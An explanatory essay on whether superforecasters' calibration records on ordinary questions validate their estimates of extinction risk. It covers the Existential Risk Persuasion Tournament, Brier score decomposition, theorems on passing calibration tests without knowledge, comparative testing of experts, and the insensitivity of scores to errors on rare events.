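# Why good calibration on frequent questions does not validate estimates of rare catastrophes

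## Why is a forecaster's track record used to vouch for an estimate of extinction risk?

A forecaster's track record is the set of that person's past probability forecasts whose outcomes are now known. People use these records to decide how much to trust a forecaster's next estimate, and some now do this for estimates of the probability that humanity will go extinct. Nobody can check an extinction forecast in time to use the result, so readers rely instead on the forecaster's record on questions such as elections or commodity prices. If that record is good, they trust the forecaster and therefore the extinction estimate.

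A probability forecast says how likely an event is, as when a friend gives herself a 75% chance of making it to dinner. A question is settled once its outcome is known. Hers is settled that evening, whether or not she comes, and only then can her forecast count as evidence of how well she forecasts. Most forecasts start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. If she has come to 18 of the last 20 dinners, her base rate is 90%, and her lower forecast of 75% suggests she knows of something that could keep her away tonight.

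Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of 100 days, rain falls on about 20 of them.

Some events are so unlikely that an ordinary track record contains few of them. A tail question is about an event with a probability of about 1% or less, such as a given American dying of a wasp or bee sting. Ezra Karger, an economist who studies forecasting, puts that chance at around 1 in 50,000 in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

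The likelihood ratio compares two forecasters by dividing the probability one gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave it. Suppose Anna gives an 80% chance of rain and Ben gives 40%. If it rains, the ratio is 2 in Anna's favour. If it stays dry, Anna gave that outcome 20% and Ben gave it 60%, so the ratio is 3 in Ben's favour. The ratios from unrelated questions multiply, so ten outcomes that each favour Anna by 2 would together favour her by about 1,000 to 1. This is why a record on ordinary questions can separate a good forecaster from a poor one quite quickly.

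### The superforecasters' record

The best-known records belong to the superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues selected for top accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournaments because it wanted more accurate and more timely intelligence forecasts (Popular Science, *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*). Five university-based groups competed to recruit forecasters and turn their judgments into the most accurate probabilities (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

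Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that during the contest, from 2011 to 2015, the project's thousands of online volunteers answered hundreds of questions about events months to a year ahead. Karger's examples are who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost and whether protests would break out in a particular country. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project beat the simple average of the crowd.

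The Good Judgment Project grouped its top 2% of forecasters together, a practice that Mellers and colleagues call tracking. Some people near the top of any ranking are there by luck, so most of them would be expected to slide back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that these superforecasters instead kept their high accuracy two years in a row, across hundreds of questions and a wide array of topics.

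That persistence is the best reason to credit them with skill, since luck alone would not have lasted. It is harder to say how much of their later accuracy came from their own ability, because Mellers and colleagues found that teamwork itself improves accuracy, and the elite teams gave each superforecaster unusually able teammates.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the summer of 2021 Tetlock and Karger applied for a grant to put much harder questions to these forecasters. The philosopher Toby Ord had published a table of his personal estimates of the risks to humanity in his book *The Precipice*, and many people were citing the table although it held only one man's views. COVID-19 had also made pandemic risk vivid. Karger recalls that he and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what a large group of people thought about such risks and could not find one.

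The result was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the group that Karger and Tetlock run with Josh Rosenberg, held from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were domain experts, meaning people who publish or work on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate.

Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were a random sample. Karger told Rodriguez that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, which may have left a more worried group of superforecasters. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. In a comment under FRI's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader quotes the full report as finding that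 about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement where concern about extinction is common.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant wrote down forecasts in private.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with superforecasters and experts with experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two kinds of forecaster had to argue with each other.
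4. Each team saw the forecasts of other teams and could revise again.

All participants answered the questions on existential risk for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each also received a random subset of 45 nearer-term questions. They had to explain their estimates at every stage, and Karger thinks the explanations totaled more than five million words.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could not reward forecasts for 2100 by their accuracy, because the outcomes would not be known for decades. It gave cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful, and it rewarded accuracy on nearer questions. For years after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say and earn more the closer they come. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with FRI, cites evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring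 also do well on short-range questions, but adds that nobody knows whether the link holds at long range.

Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. This is limited evidence for the lower estimates, because the superforecasters led on reciprocal scores by being better at guessing what other superforecasters would say. Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

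FRI spent about six months on definitions, since earlier writers had used phrases like "risk from AI" for anything from minor annoyances to the end of humanity. For the XPT, it defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as either literal extinction or a fall in the human population below 5,000. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history would count as a catastrophe. By his figures, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

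The medians below come from FRI's announcement, Hadshar's post and Karger's interview. In the first two lines, "domain experts" means all the experts together. In the AI and nuclear war lines, it means specialists in that risk. Only 29 AI experts answered the question on extinction from AI.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
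| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts' estimate is about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe, six times for extinction and eight times for extinction from AI. For asteroids and other natural causes, there is no gap. Karger's explanation is that both groups could use the past several million years as something close to a base rate for asteroid impacts. Alexander saw the same pattern elsewhere in the results, with the groups agreeing where there was clear past data and disagreeing about things that had never happened. So a reader has to choose between the two groups mainly on questions without base rates. The groups even differ on whether extinction is a tail event, as it would be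 at the superforecasters' 1%, or just an unlikely one, as it would be at the experts' 6%.

Months of debate barely narrowed the gap, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. The largest shift that Karger mentions is on extinction from AI, where the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. He gives this shift little weight because the participants had been influencing one another, which undermines the usual test of statistical significance, and because news during those months may have moved the experts anyway.

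One explanation for the stalemate is that participants spent too little time debating their central disagreements. In remarks that Alexander quotes, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, complained that participants had to divide their efforts at persuasion among 59 questions instead of concentrating on a few central disagreements. A later FRI project weakens this explanation. Its 22 participants disagreed sharply about AI and each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, yet Karger reports very little convergence there either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues favour a psychological explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to face embarrassing feedback on their accuracy. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts at long range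 but not at short range.

### From record to estimate

When debate leaves two groups this far apart, anyone who needs an estimate has to choose one on other grounds. Rodriguez gives the case of Matt Clancy, who asked whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh its dangers and found that the answer depended heavily on whose forecasts he used. Alexander's own estimate of extinction from AI was 33%, about ten times the AI experts' median and nearly ninety times the superforecasters'. He asked whether the superforecasters' record of being right obliged him to lower it. He lowered it to between 20% and 25%, and admitted that he could not make himself go further.

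The reasoning that weighed on him has three steps, and each step faces its own tests.

1. This person is accurate on questions that we can check. Whether the record shows this depends on what a Brier score measures (it is the usual yardstick, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome), on what happens to the score when events are rare, and on how the choice of questions shapes the record.
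2. Accuracy is a general skill, so a person who has it on elections and gold prices has it on extinction too. The tests are whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to rare and distant ones, and whether people can state very small probabilities accurately.
3. So this person's number for extinction deserves trust. To test this directly, one would have to find evidence that favours one extinction estimate over another, whether from humanity's survival so far, from statistical tests made for extreme events or from some better kind of record.

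Some evidence supports the idea that accuracy is a general skill. The superforecasters did well on many topics, which would be surprising if each topic needed its own talent. The training that Mellers and colleagues tested also taught habits that apply almost anywhere, such as looking for a comparable class of past events and averaging several estimates. Hadshar adds that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than specialists who all work in one field.

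However, Karger points out that most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Hadshar finds only limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields, to long-range forecasts or to events unlike those in their records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the first 38 settled questions from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and found no link between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk. Three months before the tournament opened, its organisers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for long-run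 outcomes are hard to find.

There is also a case for siding with the experts. Karger says people who have been accurate in regular times are the natural choice if the world goes on much as before. But their record counts for less if a technology is changing so fast that only those at the frontier understand it.

Even if forecasting skill is general, groups with good records may give very different estimates. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe at 30% on a question very like the XPT's, where superforecasters put it at 9%. He suspects that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about such risks. A commenter on FRI's announcement listed Metaculus among a few forecasters and groups with strong recent results and higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but conceded that the sample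 was tiny and heavily confounded. Karger warns that the true probability may not lie between the estimates of the groups that happened to be asked, so averaging them is not safe either.

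## What does a Brier score measure, and can a calibrated forecaster know nothing?

The case for trusting superforecasters on extinction starts from their accuracy on settled questions, which their tournaments measured by Brier score, where lower is better. To get a low score, a forecaster has to be calibrated and also has to tell likelier events from less likely ones. Someone can be perfectly calibrated without being able to make that distinction, and some strategies even produce good calibration with no knowledge of the subject.

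### How the score works

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something they did not believe. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) describes forecasters "playing the system" under the scoring systems of the day, because it was often easier to predict which forecast would score well than to predict the weather.

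His score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

The Brier score is the average of (f − o)² over N questions, where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Zero is a perfect score, 1 is the worst, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

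Published Brier scores use two scales. Brier's own formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, including "no", so on a yes/no question it gives exactly twice the figure above and runs from 0 to 2. The IARPA tournaments used that version, and the two scales are easy to confuse. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a forecaster who gave Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of keeping power in Syria until the end of 2016 and a 40% chance of falling. If Assad stayed, the squared gaps are 0.16 each and add up to 0.32, but the chapter prints 0.16.

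To see why the score encourages honesty, take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she says so, her expected score is 0.21. If she exaggerates to 100% it is 0.30, and if she hedges at 50% it is 0.25. In general, someone who believes q and states p expects a score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She controls only p, so she does best by setting it equal to q. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule.

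Brier also worked out what someone should forecast if they cannot tell one day from another. In his example, it rained on 3 days out of 10. The best constant forecast is then 30%, which scores 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale, while a constant 20% scores 0.22. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, and the improvement over 0.21 came from treating some days differently from others.

### Splitting the score into parts

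In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way of separating that gain from everything else in the score. Put all the questions that received the same stated probability into one group. Let nₖ be the number of questions in group k, fₖ the probability that the forecaster stated for them, gₖ the share of them that happened, and b the base rate over all N questions. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

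| Part | Formula | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | (1/N) × Σ nₖ(fₖ − gₖ)² | Penalises stated probabilities that differ from how often the events happened |
| Resolution | (1/N) × Σ nₖ(gₖ − b)² | Rewards sorting questions into groups whose frequencies lie far from the base rate |
| Uncertainty | b(1 − b) | Rewards nothing, since it depends only on the questions; it is the score for always stating the base rate |

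The derivation uses only the definition of variance. Within one group the forecaster always says fₖ, so the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome is (fₖ − gₖ)² + gₖ(1 − gₖ), where gₖ is the group's average outcome and the second term is the variance of the outcomes around it. Averaged over the groups, the first term is the calibration error and the second is the variance within groups. The total variance of the outcomes, b(1 − b), is the uncertainty, and it equals the variance within groups plus the variance between them, which is the resolution. The variance within groups is therefore uncertainty minus resolution, so the Brier score is calibration error plus uncertainty minus resolution.

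Suppose three forecasters answer the same 200 questions, 100 of which resolve yes. Forecaster X gives 20% to 100 questions, of which 20 resolve yes, and 80% to the other 100, of which 80 resolve yes. Forecaster Y gives 50% to all 200. Forecaster Z gives 75% to every question that resolves yes and 25% to every question that resolves no.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
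|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Z | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

X and Y are both perfectly calibrated, but Y knows only that about half of such events happen. Dawid made the same point in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) with the example of a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day and so passes any simple check of calibration. Z is the only miscalibrated forecaster of the three but has by far the best score.

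Z's pattern comes from *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023), which concludes that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. The main reason is that anyone can repair calibration after the fact. If it rains on 40% of the days on which a forecaster says 70%, a listener can read "70%" as "40%". Foster and Hart prove that a listener can do this as the forecasts arrive, by replacing each one with the past frequency of rain on days with the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration error. Relabeling a group of days cannot improve resolution, because it does not move any day to a different group, so a forecaster's knowledge of the subject shows up in resolution.

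The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare Brier scores from different sets of questions. X needed skill to score 0.16 on questions with a base rate of 50%. Someone with no skill would get the same score on questions with a base rate of 20% by saying 20% every time. The rarer the events, the better the score from always forecasting the base rate.

Calibration and resolution remain distinct under other scores. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that the same kind of split holds for every proper scoring rule in the class they study. They also prove that a forecasting method with good calibration by the Brier score has good calibration by every bounded proper score. This second result does not cover the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened and has no upper limit. Resolution is more sensitive to the choice of score, which can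 change which of two calibrated forecasters has the better record. In one of their examples, a perfectly calibrated forecaster does at least as well as a perfectly calibrated rival by the Brier score but worse by a different proper score.

### Reliability diagrams

Calibration is also called reliability. A reliability diagram shows the stated probability on the horizontal axis and how often the events happened on the vertical axis, with one point for each group of forecasts. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. X has points at 20% and 80%, Y has one at 50%, and all three lie on the diagonal.

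A point below the diagonal means the forecaster overstated the probability. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes Philip Tetlock on two groups of pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. The "boomsters" gave 65% to rosy scenarios, of which 15% came true, and the "doomsters" gave 70% to bleak scenarios, of which 12% came true. Both points would fall far below the diagonal. In the research Dawid cites, experienced weather forecasters were well calibrated on the whole.

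The diagram does not show how many forecasts lie behind each point. Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough, because one also has to know how often the forecaster used each probability. Suppose someone says 50% on 180 questions, 20% on ten and 80% on ten, and is perfectly calibrated at each probability. Their diagram contains both of X's points, but their resolution is only 0.009, a tenth of X's, so their forecasts are almost as uninformative as Y's.

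Points based on only a few forecasts are also unreliable. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 30% ten times, between one and five of the events will happen about 92% of the time, so the point can easily land at 10% or 50%. At the low end of the scale, a point may give almost no information about the true chance. If 50 events are each forecast at 1% and none happens, the point sits at zero. That result would occur 61% of the time if the true chance were 1%, but also 95% of the time if it were 0.1% and 22% of the time if it were 3%. Careful diagrams therefore show the number of forecasts behind each point, either next to the point or in a bar chart.

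Measuring calibration also requires deciding which forecasts to group together. Foster and Vohra point out that the intuitive definition of calibration becomes meaningless if a forecaster never repeats a number. Every group then holds a single question, its observed frequency is 0% or 100%, and the formula counts the whole Brier score as calibration error. In practice analysts pool neighbouring forecasts, which is often necessary because forecasters use many different probabilities. Mellers and colleagues found that tournament forecasters used 22 to 30 a year on average. But pooling discards information, since superforecasters' scores got worse when the researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points.

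Grouping forecasts could hide important differences between estimates of extinction risk. If an analyst pools everything from 0% to 10%, the diagram does not distinguish the XPT superforecasters' 1% from the domain experts' 6%.

### Finley's tornadoes

The first public dispute about how to score forecasts of rare events took place in 1884, long before the Brier score, and Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs it. Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast from March to May of that year whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He usually did so twice a day. He then published the percentage of his forecasts that had been correct, which was above 95%. Pooled over the three months, his results were these:

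| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time, without looking at a weather map, would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare.

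Gilbert and two others proposed better measures within months, and their answers differed widely:

- Gilbert removed the successes that luck alone would bring. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 1.8 of them would have coincided with a tornado. With those taken out, Gilbert's "ratio of success" was 0.216.
- The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught, 28 out of 51, and subtracted the share of quiet occasions on which he gave a false alarm, 72 out of 2,752. The result was 0.523.
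- The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got 0.142. His formula works out as Peirce's figure multiplied by a matching one for the forecasts: the share of Finley's alarms that a tornado followed, minus the share of his all-clears that one followed.

Peirce's figure is much higher because he divides the 72 false alarms by thousands of quiet occasions, so they barely lower it. Doolittle's also depends on how often an alarm was right, and most of Finley's were wrong. Anyone choosing between the two figures has to decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed tornado, which can't be determined from the counts. Doolittle came to distrust the whole exercise, writing in 1888 that removing chance from percentages that mix such different kinds of forecast "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

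The score also depended on what counted as a success. For the forecasts of June 1885, a critic named Curtis got 0.14 on Gilbert's measure. Another critic, Hazen, gave partial credit for tornadoes near the forecast district and got 49% for the same month.

Murphy's decomposition helps explain what went wrong with the 96.6%. Finley did not give probabilities, but his forecasts can be scored as if he had meant 100% and 0%. His Brier score is then about 0.034, roughly twice as bad as the 0.018 for always stating the base rate of 1.8%. The excess is all calibration error, since tornadoes followed only 28% of his alarms. But they followed less than 1% of his all-clears, so a tornado was about 33 times more likely after an alarm. Reading his "tornado" as 28% and his "no tornado" as 0.85% would have given a score of 0.015, better than the base rate. Finley could tell dangerous days from safe ones,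 yet he had a lower percentage correct than someone who could not. Even after the correction, his knowledge improves on the base rate's score by only about 0.0025, because so few of the questions involve a tornado.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Always saying 50% keeps Y calibrated only if Y knows the base rate and that rate holds across the questions. Economists and statisticians have asked the harder question of whether a person with no knowledge at all can pass a calibration test whatever happens.

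Dawid set out the usual form of the test. A forecaster gives a probability of rain each day, learns the next day whether it rained, and repeats this for a very long time. The tester then checks calibration on the days when the forecast was near some value, such as 30%. The tester may also check other sets of days, as long as the choice of each day does not depend on that day's weather.

According to Dawid, a forecaster who knows nothing about weather will be calibrated by following a simple rule, as long as the share of rainy days settles to some value. After n days, r of them rainy, the rule gives a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) that the next day will be rainy. The rule fails if the tester looks only at days that follow a rainy day, since rain often comes in spells, and it can fail even over all days if the climate keeps changing.

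Foster and Vohra (1998) proved a much stronger result in *Asymptotic Calibration*. A forecaster who is allowed to randomise the forecasts can make the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as desired, whatever the weather does. In Hart's (2015) example of randomising, the forecaster says either 25% or 60%, each with probability one half.

A forecaster must randomise to guarantee good calibration. Imagine an opponent who controls the weather and can predict the forecast. The opponent keeps it dry whenever the forecast is a 50% or higher chance of rain, and makes it rain whenever the forecast is lower. The stated probability and the observed frequency then differ by at least 50 percentage points in every group of forecasts, so the squared calibration error never falls below 0.25. If the forecaster draws the number at random, the opponent can know the odds of each forecast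 but not which one will be drawn, and this strategy stops working.

The proof in Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey treats the problem as a game between the forecaster and this opponent, whom they call Nature:

1. The forecaster's loss is the calibration error at the end of the sequence.
2. Suppose that Nature had to announce in advance how it would choose the weather, including any dice it would roll. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day and state it, rounded to the nearest 1/k. Over a long enough sequence the expected calibration error would be at most 1/k.
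3. The minimax theorem applies to finite games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. It says that if a player can hold the loss to some level against every announced strategy, then a single randomised strategy holds it to that level with no announcement at all.
4. So the forecaster has a strategy that works against every possible sequence of weather.

The guarantee requires that the forecaster make forecasts one at a time, see each outcome before giving the next forecast, and know that calibration is the test. The weather may depend on everything the forecaster has done so far, but not on the current random draw. The sequence also has to be long. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that the error of such strategies shrinks in general no faster than one over the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving the error takes at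 least four times as many forecasts.

A stricter test also checks calibration on selected days, which can reveal mistakes that the overall record hides. Suppose the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, rain, rain, and a forecaster says 50% every day. The forecasts are calibrated over all days, over odd days and over even days, yet it always rains after two dry days. A tester who checked those days would catch the mistake. But according to the survey, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that a forecaster can pass any list of such checks that the tester could write down, even an infinite one.

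Sandroni then showed that the same problem affects any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of forecasts and almost always passes a person who states the true probabilities, whatever those are. A person who knows nothing can pass such a test just as often. The proof again treats forecasting as a game. If the process that generates the weather were announced, the forecaster could pass by stating the true probabilities. The minimax theorem then implies that some randomised strategy passes just as often when the process is not announced. Keeping the test secret does not help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones.

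The result can fail if one of its assumptions is dropped. The economist Colin Stewart shows that effective testing is generally possible if the tester starts with beliefs about which weather processes are likely and accepts a small chance, by those beliefs, of failing a true expert. The survey also describes a test by Fortnow and Vohra in which some sequences of outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors. A strategy for passing this test without knowledge may exist, but carrying it out would require factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

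These theorems show that good calibration alone does not establish that a forecaster understands the subject. They are not evidence against the superforecasters, because nothing suggests that the superforecasters used strategies of this kind, and the tournaments ranked them by Brier score, which also depends on resolution. The strategies also need regular feedback. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored experts on forecasts up to 25 years ahead, and over that span a forecaster gets few outcomes to learn from.

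A good Brier score does not prove that a forecaster's probabilities are right, because the best achievable score depends on how unpredictable the events are. If rain were as random as a coin toss, the best possible forecaster would score 0.25 in the long run. A tester who does not know how predictable the events are cannot tell whether a score of 0.16 is close to the best achievable or far from it. For this reason, Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot establish that a single forecaster is right.

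### Comparing two forecasters

Tests that compare experts have received much less attention than tests of a single expert, as *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) observes, but they give better results. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, assume that one of two experts knows the true probabilities and the tester does not know which. Their test always identifies the informed expert, to any desired degree of precision, within a fixed, finite time. The tester needs no prior knowledge of the true probabilities and uses only forecasts the experts actually made.

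According to the survey, their test can be read as a likelihood ratio test, and the example of Anna and Ben shows why such a test works. Suppose Anna's 80% is the true chance of rain every day and Ben always says 40%. The ratio of Ben's probability to Anna's for what actually happened is 0.5 on a rainy day and 3 on a dry one, so its average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1. The average is 1 whatever probabilities Ben gives, and the product of these ratios over any number of days also averages 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most one time in 20. So the chance that the product ever reaches 20 in Ben's favour is at most 5%, whatever strategy he uses.

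Anna's lead typically grows by a factor of about 1.4 a day and passes 20 to 1 after about nine days. If Ben said 79%, her lead would take nearly 10,000 days to pass 20 to 1. The comparison separates two forecasters quickly only when they disagree substantially about questions that get settled.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why a rival matters. A lone charlatan can hedge across all the ways the weather might behave, and no test can expose the hedge without sometimes failing an honest expert. An informed rival's forecasts follow the way the weather actually behaves, so the tester can compare the charlatan's forecasts with them.

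*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) uses calibration instead. In its cross-calibration test, each expert must be calibrated on the days when the other experts gave some particular forecast. Y's constant 50% is perfectly calibrated over all 200 questions, but Y fails the test because only 20 events happened on the 100 questions where X said 20%. X passes because Y gives the same forecast on every question, so X only has to be calibrated overall. A true expert is sure to pass whatever the others do, and uninformed experts fail for all but a "small" set of true processes, where "small" is a technical term from topology and does not mean improbable. The test often can't rank two experts, because both may pass or both may fail. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) goes back to the likelihood ratio to compare two experts.

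These results assume that the charlatan cannot foresee the rival's forecasts. According to the survey, a charlatan who knows how the rival will forecast and how the tester will compare them in effect faces a known test, so Sandroni's result applies again.

Most of the guarantees also assume that one of the experts knows the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni studied tests meant to select such an expert, and found that if none of the experts knows the truth, they can independently produce false forecasts that pass. Feinberg and Stewart, however, show that a test similar to their own resists manipulation by several experts at once, even when none of them knows the truth.

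Neither the superforecasters nor the domain experts can claim to know the true probability of extinction. A likelihood ratio could show which group did better on the settled questions both answered, but that group could still be far from the truth.

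## What happens to a score when the events are rare?

A forecaster can misjudge a rare event by a factor of a hundred and barely change their Brier score. If the event does not happen, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.01² = 0.0001, and someone who gave it 0.01% scores 0.00000001. Averaged over 400 questions, the difference is about 0.00000025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives the superforecasters' Brier score as 0.086. In a 400-question record with that score, answering 1% instead of 0.01% would raise the score from 0.086 to 0.08600025.

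Luck affects the average score far more than the tail forecast does. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected score is 1/6, but the score on a single question typically differs from that by about 0.2. Averaging over 400 questions divides this spread by √400 = 20, so luck typically shifts the average by about 0.01, which is 40,000 times the effect of the tail forecast.

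Even if the event happens, the Brier score barely separates the two forecasters. The one who said 1% scores 0.9801 and the one who said 0.01% scores 0.9998. Averaged over 400 questions, that difference is 0.00005, which is still 200 times smaller than the effect of luck.

Yet the two forecasts are very far apart. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* (2018) points out that an error of five percentage points is more serious near 0% or 100% than in the middle, and measures this with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. On this scale, 60% and 65% are 0.21 apart, and 90% and 95% are 0.75 apart. The forecasts of 0.01% and 1% are about 4.6 apart, as are 50% and 99%. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000.

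### How much luck there is in an ordinary record

Even without questions about rare events, a few hundred questions may not be enough to rank good forecasters. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulated tournaments of 100 questions and found only a small correlation between contestants' scores and their accuracy. In one of its cases, every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores exactly 25. A rival who picks 30% or 70% at random for each question has a worse expected score of 29, but will beat the perfect forecaster about 1.8% of the time by guessing the right side on at least 61 questions. If 300 such rivals enter, about five of them should finish ahead of the perfect forecaster.

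*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) ran a similar test on a real contest in which 57 people forecast 64 matches. The researchers took one contestant's forecasts as the true probabilities, simulated the results and counted how often that person won. When they used the actual winner's forecasts, the contest needed about 576 matches to give the winner a 95% chance of coming first. When they used the forecasts of the person who came third, it needed about 1,024 to give that person the same chance.

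Detecting a smaller advantage takes more predictions. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting systems, calculates that it would take 2,200 to 15,500 predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.003 to 0.008 over the market consensus. On tail questions, the advantage can be thousands of times smaller.

### When zero beats a reasonable estimate

Besides being insensitive to errors on rare events, the Brier score can rank the worse of two forecasts first. If the stated probability is p and the true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The score therefore penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes. But an underestimate can't be larger than q, because probabilities stop at zero, while an overestimate can be many times q. So anyone who states more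 than 2q gets a worse expected score than someone who states zero.

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers this a serious defect. In his first example, an event has a 10% chance. A forecaster who always says 0% gets a better Brier score, by 1/80, than one who always says 25%, even though the first is completely wrong one time in ten on average. In his second example, the event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and a forecast of 0 beats a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson calls the 1 in 400 forecast a reasonably good attempt at a very small probability and the forecast of 0 a failure. He concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score.

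In the Brier score's defense, *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) reports Leonard Savage's result that the quadratic rule, of which the Brier score is a version, is the only proper score for yes/no questions whose penalty is symmetric. If the truth is 10% and a forecaster says 20%, the error adds the same expected penalty as it would if the truth were 20% and the forecaster said 10%. Reinhard Selten showed that this also holds for questions with more than two answers. The Brier score is also still proper, since Jewson's complaint concerns how it ranks two wrong forecasts. Whether that ranking is a mistake depends on whether the absolute or the relative size of the error matters. An error of two percentage points is harmless in a forecast of tomorrow's rain, but it could make up the whole estimate of the risk of extinction.

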